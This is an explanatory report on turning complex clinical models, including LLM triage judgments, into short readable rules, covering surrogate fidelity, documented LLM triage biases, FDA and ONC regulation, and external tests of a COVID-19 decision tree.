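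PATTERN's general version also overestimates the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, since they are less likely to reoffend than white people with the same score. Some may therefore lose the chance to earn extra days. Earlier versions had the same problem, and rebuilding the tool neither solved it nor made it worse. The Department of Justice later moved the cut-offs, which reduced the racial impact. Prison officials have begun work on measuring new convictions instead of arrests, which might reduce the difference further.

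Annual reviews found mistakes that good average accuracy had not revealed. The first review found that PATTERN's developers had made errors in scoring, coding and specifying some items, which led to the rebuilt version that prisons adopted in 2022. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) describes itself as the tool's first external validation, three years after the January 2020 version. Labrecque and Hester also conduct the official reviews, so the validation was not fully independent of those reviews.

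The 2024 review found that prisons were still not applying PATTERN exactly as its developers had tested it. In the tested version, people waiting for a place on a high-school equivalency course do not count as enrolled, but prison staff count them as participants. The printed points are the same in both cases, so reading the rules would not reveal the difference. A hospital therefore has to check how staff fill in each item as well as whether the rules are correct.

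## Is it better to copy a model or to learn rules from outcomes?

A hospital with plenty of reliable outcomes should usually learn its rules from them, because a surrogate can repeat its teacher's mistakes and make new ones. Copying makes more sense when the outcome is rare, takes years to appear, goes unrecorded or has been distorted by treatment. Even then, the hospital needs evidence that the teacher's judgments are worth copying, because studies of LLMs in emergency triage have found faults that a faithful surrogate would reproduce.

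### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a well-known case against surrogates. A surrogate is wrong in some cases unless it matches its teacher perfectly, and then the teacher is no longer needed. Developers can often learn equally accurate readable rules directly from the data, so they have little reason to build the complex model. Rudin wrote mainly about surrogates that explain a model still in use, so parts of the argument change when the surrogate makes the decisions.

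Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. But when a surrogate replaces its teacher, some of its disagreements may correct the teacher's errors. If a teacher's yes-or-no verdicts are right for 90% of patients and the surrogate agrees with the teacher on 92% of patients, the surrogate could be right for between 82% and 98% of them.

A surrogate that matched its teacher perfectly would suit a hospital very well, since the hospital wants to stop using the teacher, but perfect fidelity is hard to prove. If a surrogate matches its teacher on all 300 test cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 1%. If the teacher raised an alarm in only 15 of those cases, the surrogate could be missing up to 18% of the teacher's alarms.

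The most important claim is that developers can learn equally good rules directly from outcomes. Rudin limits it mainly to structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and fixing data problems that readable models had revealed helped more than changing the algorithm. In medicine, *Using Data-Driven Rules to Predict Mortality in Severe Community Acquired Pneumonia* (Wu, Rosenfeld and Clermont, 2014) reports that readable rules learned from outcomes predicted deaths better than several complex models.

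*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar result with 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its readable model predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. But the model consisted of 56 graphs, so no one could use it as a bedside rule.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models. Many different models usually predict about equally well on a limited set of data, and Rudin calls this group the Rashomon set. If the group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a conjecture, and developers still have to find the simple model. Copying may therefore have a disadvantage, because a surrogate has to resemble one particular complex model, while rules learned from outcomes can be any simple model that predicts well.

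A small tree can use only the coded values it receives, whether developers fit it to an LLM's verdicts or to outcomes. A surrogate tree therefore can't use a doctor's unstructured notes, even though the LLM it copies can read them. With unlimited outcome data and a perfect fitting method, a tree fitted to outcomes would predict them at least as well as any surrogate of the same size. But real data are limited and ordinary tree algorithms are imperfect, which is how TREPAN's copies could outperform trees learned directly from 303 heart-disease records.

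### A close copy that predicted badly

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can closely match the model it copies and still predict worse than a simple model fitted directly to the data. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) to the network's predictions. This surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in those predictions. The table shows how much of the variation in real costs each model explained.

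| Model | R² for real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network outperformed the ordinary linear model by only nine percentage points. The surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, and that 8% may have included most of what made the network better.

That alone would make the surrogate perform about as well as the ordinary linear model. To do worse, it must also have copied some of the network's mistakes. For example, if the network underestimated the costs of older patients, the surrogate would too, while a linear model fitted to real costs would get their average roughly right.

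However, this does not easily explain such a large gap. If both linear models were the best fits to the same data, copied mistakes would have to account for all 11 points between them, and correcting those mistakes would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Medical costs are rarely that predictable, so part of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models. Eshbaugh writes that surrogates did worse than ordinary linear models in several cases, but the paper's tables show this for only one data set. The surrogates were also weighted sums rather than rules.

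A hospital that finds the same fidelity at two sites cannot assume that the surrogate is equally good at both. Eshbaugh's test on California house prices supports this warning. The network and its surrogate were trained on areas with middle incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest areas, which were new to both models. Yet it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richest ones.

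### What a teacher can add

Outcomes can be too rare to learn from. If a condition kills one patient in 500, then 10,000 records contain about 20 deaths, too few to support a tree with several branches. Other outcomes take years to appear, such as the cancer diagnoses that Mirai predicts up to five years ahead. A teacher model can label any number of patients without waiting for outcomes.

A teacher's probabilities can also carry more information than yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 100 patients in one group each have a 5% risk of death, and 100 in another each have a 10% risk. About one time in nine, the second group will by chance have no more deaths than the first, so the outcomes will give a tree algorithm no basis for separating them. Accurate probabilities would show the difference. But if the teacher wrongly gives both groups a 5% risk, adding more of its labels will not correct the error.

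*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an LLM's judgment is most useful when labelled records are scarce. The study compared GPT-4o with models trained on triage levels from Korean and US hospitals. Experts had reviewed the Korean levels after triage, while the US levels were nurses' original decisions.

| Method | Correct, Korea (689 training patients) | Under-triaged, Korea | Correct, US (10,000 training patients) | Under-triaged, US |
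|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 45.4% | 42.5% | 58.6% | 23.7% |
| XGBoost | 35.1% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 22.8% |
| Neural network that also read the patient's complaint | 48.4% | 34.7% | 67.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 52.0% | 12.8% | 56.8% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o did best with the small Korean data set and worst with the larger US one. In Korea it had a low rate of under-triage, but it rated 35.2% of patients as more urgent than they were. The two data sets differed in size, but the Korean test patients also came from a different hospital than the training patients. Unlike the first two models, GPT-4o could also read the patient's complaint, though a tree that copied it would lose some of that advantage.

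Such comparisons also depend on how much effort goes into the competing models. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, left XGBoost on its default settings, and the model got only 21.0% of the US patients right. With tuned settings it reached 59.3%, more than GPT-4o. A hospital told that a surrogate beat rules learned from data should ask how carefully the developers fitted those rules.

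Some judgments have no outcome to learn from. When a doctor sees a patient the same day, for example, no outcome shows whether the patient could have waited. Hospitals record triage levels, but these are staff decisions, not outcomes, and they are often wrong. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million US emergency visits in which staff gave about a third of the most urgent cases the wrong level. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be under-triaged. Rules learned from those decisions would copy the staff's mistakes, much as a surrogate copies a model's.

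### What readable rules revealed about asthma

Rules learned from outcomes can also be dangerous when treatment has changed those outcomes. Caruana and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. One method learned readable rules from past outcomes, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

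Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without it, they would have been in much greater danger. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that had kept such patients alive.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 on one data set. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern about asthma, but nobody could see it by inspecting them. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. They chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma directly.

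Testing the models on more patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same treatment. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that a model scores better on test data if it predicts that asthma lowers risk. The same model could suit a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under current care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

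The case is good evidence that readable rules can expose a fault before it harms anyone, but only if the fault appears in the rules. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rules did not mention chest pain or heart disease. A later readable model showed that the data also made both look protective, and the old neural network had probably learned this. A short tree trained to copy a faulty model could likewise leave out the fault.

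Newer records contain similar patterns. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that the risk of death in intensive care peaked at a creatinine level of about 3.5 mg/dL and then fell, although higher levels mean worse kidney function. Patients with very high levels were more likely to receive continuous dialysis, which probably explains the fall. This may also be why AgentScore's heart-failure checklist stops giving a point for creatinine above 5.0.

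Copying a conventional model trained on the same outcomes offers no protection against misleading patterns in them. An LLM has also learned from medical texts, so it may well treat asthma as a danger even if the local records suggest otherwise. This is a good reason to consider an LLM as the teacher, but LLMs have their own faults.

### Faults in LLM triage

An LLM may rely too heavily on the first thing a patient mentions. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how six LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated urgency when given growing portions of nurse-patient conversations. The LLMs used the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Removing the opening exchange about the patient's main complaint changed the accuracy of the ratings, but removing later parts made almost no difference.

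The researchers then let the LLMs choose when to give a rating. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct levels, the best LLM scored 0.295 on 50 conversations, while three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943. The clinicians generally waited longer before deciding. The LLMs could identify warning signs from later in the conversation but didn't use them well in their ratings. Their ratings also agreed with one another more than with the correct levels, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem.

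An LLM wrote these 50 conversations, so the size of the gap may differ for real patients. The six LLMs did much better with complete written records, scoring between 0.592 and 0.701. Developers who use an LLM to produce labels should therefore give it the complete record.

An LLM that relies on the patient's main complaint could be easier to copy. If its judgment depends mostly on whether the patient reports chest pain or a sore ankle, a decision tree with a few questions about the complaint will match it closely. High fidelity would then partly reflect a weakness in the LLM.

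LLMs also underuse level 1, the most urgent level. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five LLMs on more than 9,000 cases from a Boston emergency department. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned level 1 to 1.6% of the cases, while staff had assigned it to 16.8%. A surrogate fitted to Gemini's labels would have few examples of level 1 to learn from and might never assign it.

Young and Matthews mainly wanted to find out whether a patient's gender affected the ratings. They changed the name and gender in each case and counted how often the rating changed. They also repeated the test with name, age and gender hidden. The last column shows the number of times an LLM rated the female version as less urgent, divided by the number of times it rated the male version as less urgent.

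| Model | Level changed after the swap | Level changed with details hidden | Female version less urgent, per male version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

With the details hidden, the two versions of a case should be almost identical, so the remaining changes are probably inconsistent answers to the same case. Nemotron's 43.8% is therefore weak evidence of gender bias. The imbalance in DeepSeek's ratings is stronger evidence. DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the male version in about 4%, and the imbalance disappeared when the details were hidden. For chest pain, it put the woman at a disadvantage 91 times and the man 10 times.

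Other studies found different biases. Lee and colleagues tested versions of the same cases that differed only in sex and race. GPT-4o-mini rated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent than white men, with average levels of 2.38 and 3.05 (lower is more urgent). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues of nine LLMs and 1,000 emergency cases. The LLMs recommended urgent care more often when the same case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

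Asking an LLM to reason step by step does not reliably reduce bias. It did in Lee and colleagues' tests, but in Young and Matthews' study it lowered all five LLMs' agreement with human triage and made four of them change their ratings more often after the swap.

Training on recorded triage decisions may help more. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added details such as the family's insurance or how crowded the department was to children's emergency records, one at a time. They told the LLMs to ignore such details. One small LLM still changed its rating 16.0% of the time, but only 5.3% after training on about 117,000 cases with nurses' ratings. Larger and medical LLMs were not consistently steadier. The nurses' ratings may also be biased, so a steadier LLM is not necessarily fairer.

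How much a surrogate copies these faults depends on its inputs. A tree that uses the main complaint as an input can copy an LLM's reliance on it. A tree without sex as an input can still copy some gender bias through related inputs. Developers can correct some faults before fitting the tree, for example by hiding irrelevant details when the LLM labels the cases. This removed almost all the changes for Gemini 3 Flash with little loss of accuracy, but it made Nemotron much less accurate.

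### When to use outcomes, a teacher or both

Learning from outcomes works best when the outcome is known soon, is recorded for nearly everyone and doesn't depend on treatment. Whether an X-ray shows a fracture is a good example, provided the hospital can also find out whether patients who were never X-rayed had fractures. Death is a riskier choice because the sickest patients often get the most treatment, which can lead to rules that make a serious condition seem protective. Clinicians should look for such rules.

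Copying a model is easier to justify when no outcome can show whether a decision, such as "see this patient today", was right. The hospital should first have several clinicians independently judge a sample of cases and compare the teacher's judgments with theirs. The sample should include enough urgent cases to show whether the teacher misses them. If clinicians can label a few thousand cases, the hospital can fit the tree to their labels and may not need the LLM.

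Developers can also combine copying a model with learning from outcomes. AgentScore uses an LLM to generate candidate rules, then tests them against outcomes. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar past cases, 40 for each new patient, which raised its accuracy on the US data from 56.8% to 67.8%. The teacher model could be an LLM that receives such examples.

When some outcomes are available, a hospital can fit one tree to the teacher's verdicts and another of the same size to the outcomes, then test both on the same new patients. Similarly, Rudin proposes requiring companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are. No known study has made this comparison with a frontier LLM as the teacher.

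Clinicians would benefit most from reviewing the patients on whom the two trees disagree. With the pneumonia data, a tree fitted to outcomes might rate people with asthma as low risk, while a tree fitted to an LLM's verdicts might rate them as high risk. Clinicians would then have reason to check how those patients had been treated, even if both trees were similarly accurate overall.

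## What do regulators ask of such rules?

US regulators ask little of a short rule set before a hospital uses it. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from medical-device review if it meets four legal conditions, including that clinicians can check the basis for its advice. A distilled rule can probably meet that condition, but only if its developer explains where the rule came from and how well it works on patients. Makers of certified electronic health records currently must supply much of this information for their predictive tools, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

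### When US law exempts decision software

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January and replaced one that was only 23 days old. It isn't legally binding, but it tells developers which products the agency intends to regulate. Software is exempt if it meets all of these conditions:

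- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a published guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

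Frier Levitt, a US law firm, points out that exempt software avoids the FDA's premarket review. This means the agency doesn't check the rules' accuracy or fidelity before hospitals use them. The exemption covers only software that advises professionals, not an app that gives the same advice directly to patients.

Most bedside rules use inputs that the FDA accepts. A single potassium or blood-pressure result counts as medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. Software can use a doctor's written finding of atrial fibrillation, but software that analyses the heart tracing is a device. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements, so an item such as "lung function has fallen by at least 15% in five years" is harder to classify.

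These conditions apply to the data that the software itself uses, so distillation could move a model's judgment outside device review. Suppose a teacher model scores mammograms, and developers fit a decision tree to those scores using only age, family history and the radiologist's written findings. The teacher is a device because it analyses images, but the tree might not be, even though it imitates the teacher and has lost some of the teacher's information.

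An input also needs a recognised link to patient care. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would if the software also used genetic data with no established relevance. The diabetes tree that used a fungal nail infection as a sign of low risk could have the same problem, since the physician who read it knew of no link between the infection and low risk.

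Exempt software can inform a clinician's judgment but not replace it. A tree that outputs "half dose" looks more like an instruction than a recommendation, and the FDA considers software that issues a specific directive to be a device. However, it won't enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency also considers urgency, and would regulate the cardiovascular software if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

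The FDA revised its guidance after criticism of the 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee argued that the agency had added restrictions not in the law.

The table applies the 2026 guidance to rules and models from earlier sections. Its entries are inferences, not FDA decisions, and the first three also depend on whether clinicians can review the basis of the advice.

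| Rule set or model | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list for stroke risk over the next year | Not regulated | Uses age and diagnoses, much like the FDA's cardiovascular example |
| Kidney-drug tree | Not regulated if its answer is the only appropriate one | Gives a single answer |
| Cystic fibrosis checklist | Uncertain | One item depends on repeated lung-function readings |
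| Emergency triage tree | Probably a device | Supports decisions that clinicians must make quickly |
| AsymMirai | Device | Analyses mammograms |

### Can clinicians review the basis of a distilled rule?

According to a summary in the National Law Review, developers should do several things to meet the review condition. They should state the software's intended use and users, describe the inputs and their quality, and explain the methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language. The software should also show the patient information relevant to its recommendation.

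The FDA will also consider how quickly the clinician has to decide and how automated the software is, according to another article in the National Law Review. A short rule has an advantage here because a nurse can read a four-item checklist in seconds. But the nurse would have no time to look into where the items came from, so the developer would have to explain that before the hospital starts using the checklist.

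A printed tree shows which facts led to an answer, but not why its thresholds were chosen. One question in the spironolactone tree is whether a patient's creatinine clearance is at or below 71.9. A doctor can easily check that patients with clearances of 71 and 73 fall on opposite sides of that threshold, but the tree doesn't show why they should get different advice.

Rules learned from outcomes can have equally odd thresholds, but their developers can at least report what happened to the patients on each side. A surrogate's threshold marks a point where the teacher's answers changed, and there may be no good reason for that change.

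The FDA's examples suggest that this difference matters. The agency does not intend to regulate software that drafts a report from a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. If the software instead used information that nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources, the agency would treat it as a device. An LLM's unexplained verdicts are not guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, so the FDA could also treat a tree that relies on nothing else as a device.

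Developers can address the problem by testing the tree on patients. The FDA accepts information other than guidelines and studies if someone has independently verified that it is accurate, reliable and supported by evidence. A developer could therefore print the results for each branch of the tree. Suppose a branch labelled "urgent" covers 200 past patients, and the LLM rated 170 of them as urgent. That figure describes only the LLM's opinion. The developer could give clinicians evidence to judge the rule by adding that 60 of the 200 (30%) needed intensive care within a day, compared with 1% of patients in the "not urgent" branches.

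On this reading, a surrogate can meet the review condition without an explanation of how its teacher works internally. Besides the tree itself, the developer would have to disclose which model supplied the labels, how the tree was fitted, and how well the tree predicts real outcomes. The FDA could take a stricter view, especially for urgent decisions.

When an LLM reads the notes and fixed rules make the decision, the clinician also has to be able to check what the LLM extracted. Vera Zúñiga's system required an exact quotation from the note for each claim, which makes this check quick. Omissions are harder to catch, since the clinician would have to read the whole note to find a fact that the LLM had missed.

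### What would device review examine?

When decision software counts as a medical device, the FDA assesses whether it is safe and effective. Fidelity, or how often a surrogate agrees with its teacher, measures neither. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are seriously ill, and the teacher flags 1,800 patients, 900 of them seriously ill. The surrogate drops 180 of those flags and adds none, so it agrees with the teacher on 98.2% of all patients. Agreement would be 98.2% whether the surrogate caught 900 of the seriously ill patients, as the teacher did, or only 720.

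| The 180 lost flags | Seriously ill patients the surrogate finds | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All for patients who were not seriously ill | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Half for each kind of patient | 810 of 1,000 | 81% |
| All for seriously ill patients | 720 of 1,000 | 72% |

Every row has the same fidelity and the same separate figures for positives and negatives, which the FDA requests for diagnostic tests. Yet the surrogate misses 100 seriously ill patients in the first row, the same number as its teacher, and 280 in the last row. A reviewer would therefore need the patients' outcomes to tell these cases apart.

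Fidelity could still be useful as supporting evidence. If the teacher had already performed well in a trial, a close match would be a reason to expect similar results from the surrogate, and reviewers could examine the patients on whom the two disagreed. If the teacher were a general-purpose LLM untested for the task, a close match would show only that the surrogate was a good copy.

Developers have also lost one source of advice about what evidence to collect. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. The withdrawal did not change the legal standard of safety and effectiveness.

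A device can be authorised without anyone having shown that it helps patients. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
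| An evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

The search could have missed studies in other registries or studies that did not name the device clearly. Some devices do a narrow technical job, such as measuring a structure on a scan, and may not need a trial that measures deaths. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that few authorised AI devices have been shown to benefit patients. Most of the studies were observational, and many had small groups of similar patients or left out vulnerable people.

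Lunde attributes the gap partly to a review route that relies on comparing a new device with one already on the market. A developer who distilled an authorised model into a simple rule might want to use the same kind of comparison, but it would provide no evidence about patient outcomes if nobody had tested the original model's effect on them.

US law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The developer describes future changes and how it will test them, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. Moving one threshold in a surrogate tree because of new patient outcomes is a small change that reviewers can easily follow, but refitting the tree to a newer LLM could change most of its questions. Even when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly extracted trees from the same model, about a third of the forks differed between trees.

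A sensible plan for a surrogate would therefore set limits on the new tree's results as well as on the fitting procedure. For example, it could require every new version to find at least 95% of urgent cases in a fixed set of patients with known outcomes, and set a minimum for each patient group. The developer would need to replace some of those patients over time, because repeatedly choosing trees that do well on the same set would overstate their performance.

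### Copying a model that auditors cannot open

Banks face a similar problem when they must account for a model they cannot inspect or retrain. In *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020) propose building a new model, called a copy, that reproduces the original's decisions but has a property the original lacks, such as being readable. Their case study is a model that predicts mortgage defaults among people who are not yet the bank's clients.

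They compare copying with two other ways to correct a model's faults. A company can retrain the model or add a wrapper, a separate component that supplies something the model lacks, such as an estimate of its confidence.

| Method | Needs the training data | Needs access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Wrapper | Yes | No |
| Copy | No | No |

A hospital that rents a frontier model over the internet usually has neither the model's training data nor access to its internals, so under this scheme copying is the only one of the three methods it can use. A copy would also keep working after the supplier withdrew or changed the model, although it would not gain from any improvements.

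Unceta and colleagues say an audit should cover four things: whether people can understand the decisions, whether the decisions are accurate, whether they are fair, and whether the system protects private data. A readable copy directly addresses only the first, though it may help with privacy if developers fit it to invented cases instead of real records. Unceta and colleagues describe their proposal as preliminary.

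A bank that keeps using the original model could show an auditor a copy that hides the model's faults, as in the experiments on fairwashing. A regulator who receives a readable tree should therefore ask for a sample of the original model's real decisions and check whether the tree produces the same ones.

### The end of the federal model card

Electronic health record systems in US hospitals are usually certified under a federal programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC describes the programme as voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, the programme's rules have required certified software to include a label, often called a model card, for any predictive tool it offers.

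DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) gives the definition of a predictive tool as technology that supports decisions using "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data", whatever its level of risk or intended use. A surrogate tree would probably qualify, because developers derive it from a set of cases and the teacher's answers, but an identical tree copied by hand from a guideline would not. It is less clear whether LLM-written rules qualify, since the LLM learned from training data but the finished rules may not be derived from such data.

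The label therefore gave hospitals information they could not get from the printed rules. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), it had 31 items, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

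ONC removed both duties in its HTI-5 rule, released on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification requirements and revises seven, including decision support. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that developers will no longer have to display the label, keep it up to date, or show certifiers how they watch for a decline in the model's performance.

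Most of HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A few parts take effect on 1 January 2027.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens on developers and encourage innovation. Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for removing the label. ONC found that clinicians rarely opened it during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for all of HTI-5, not for the label alone.

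A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label. Some pointed out that its main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a strong objection, because a hospital committee needs the information only before a tool goes live and when the tool changes. The label could have influenced which tools the hospital bought even if few people opened it during care.

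ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, since the FDA does not review exempt software before sale. A developer who wants the exemption still has to let clinicians review the basis for the advice, so Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far when it concludes that only the rule against discrimination still applies to many such tools. But the developer can decide that its own explanation is good enough, and the FDA may never look at it. The certification label gave hospitals a standard list of facts to compare across products.

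Hospitals can still obtain those facts by requiring them in purchase contracts, for the original product and for each update. The 31 items would not be enough for a distilled rule. A hospital should also ask which version of which model was the teacher, how many of the teacher's alarms the rule reproduces in each patient group, and what the rule does when an input is missing. If the hospital distilled the rule itself, it has to record the answers, because no vendor will have them.

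Such records have revealed problems in WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that does use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain records about the pilot. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, Medicare officials, without announcing it, sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers for problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials.

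In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved. The suppliers earn part of their pay from the savings on denied treatments, which gives them a reason to be strict. A hospital could usefully make the same comparison for a triage rule, but only if it records the rule's result separately from the clinician's final decision.

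## How have hospitals tested such rules?

Researchers have tested several short rule sets outside the hospitals where they were developed, usually by checking the rules' predictions against old patient records. The clearest example of rules simplified from a complex model is a three-question decision tree for predicting COVID-19 deaths. It was right for 86% of patients in Wuhan, where it originated, but for fewer than half in Dutch and French hospitals. Researchers have tested a seizure score and an emergency score more fully, but mainly for how well they predict rather than whether patients do better when staff use them. None of these rule sets came from an LLM, so a hospital that wanted to use LLM-distilled rules could not rely on these results and would have to run its own tests.

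### The COVID-19 tree from Wuhan

In 2020, Yan and colleagues published a decision tree for predicting which hospital patients with COVID-19 would die. They used XGBoost to pick the three most informative of more than 70 blood tests, then fitted a single small tree to those three:

- If lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases, is above 365 units per litre, the tree predicts death.
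- If LDH is lower and C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation, is no higher than 41.2 mg per litre, it predicts survival.
- If LDH is lower but CRP is above 41.2, it predicts survival for patients whose lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of their white blood cells, and death for the rest.

Yan and colleagues used a complex model to choose the tree's inputs, but they fitted the tree to patients' deaths and recoveries rather than to the model's predictions. The tree is therefore only partly a surrogate for the model. Its failures elsewhere were errors in predicting patients' outcomes, rather than in reproducing the model's predictions.

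Yan and colleagues reported that their decision tree was more than 90% accurate on a separate group of patients, as Ferreira (2022) notes in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*. That group had 110 patients, of whom only 13 died. Even if the tree had caught all 13 deaths, it could still miss up to 21% of deaths in the long run.

Dutch and French researchers soon tried the tree on their own patients and published the data. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) compared the tree with age alone on both datasets and on the Wuhan data. The counts below are calculated backwards from the paper's figures. They fit the published AUROCs exactly if the columns headed "sensitivity" and "specificity" actually hold the shares of survival and death predictions that were correct.

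| | Wuhan | Netherlands | France (intensive care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 344 | 305 | 116 |
| Deaths | 154 | 61 | 42 |
| Tree predicted death | 182 | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths the tree missed | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Survivors it expected to die | 38 | 147 | 61 |
| Tree's AUROC | 0.868 | 0.633 | 0.552 |
| AUROC of age alone | 0.833 | 0.775 | 0.645 |

The tree still predicted most of the deaths in Europe, but it also predicted death for 60% of Dutch survivors and 82% of French survivors. In French intensive care, it predicted death for 100 of 116 patients, which would be little help to a doctor deciding whom to treat first.

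Age alone ranked patients better than the tree did in both countries. AUROC somewhat favours age, because age can rank every patient while the tree only sorts them into two groups. But a single age cut-off also beat the tree in the Netherlands, where its sensitivity and specificity averaged 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the tree. The researchers may have chosen that cut-off to suit the Dutch data. Even in Wuhan, the tree's lead over age was small enough to be due to chance.

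The most reliable result comes from London, where Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) tested the tree and 21 other models on 411 patients, of whom 115 died, in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*. Guidance recommends that an external validation include at least 100 patients with the outcome being predicted, and neither the Dutch nor the French data had that many. The tree had an AUROC of 0.58, the lowest of the ten models for predicting death, while age alone had 0.76.

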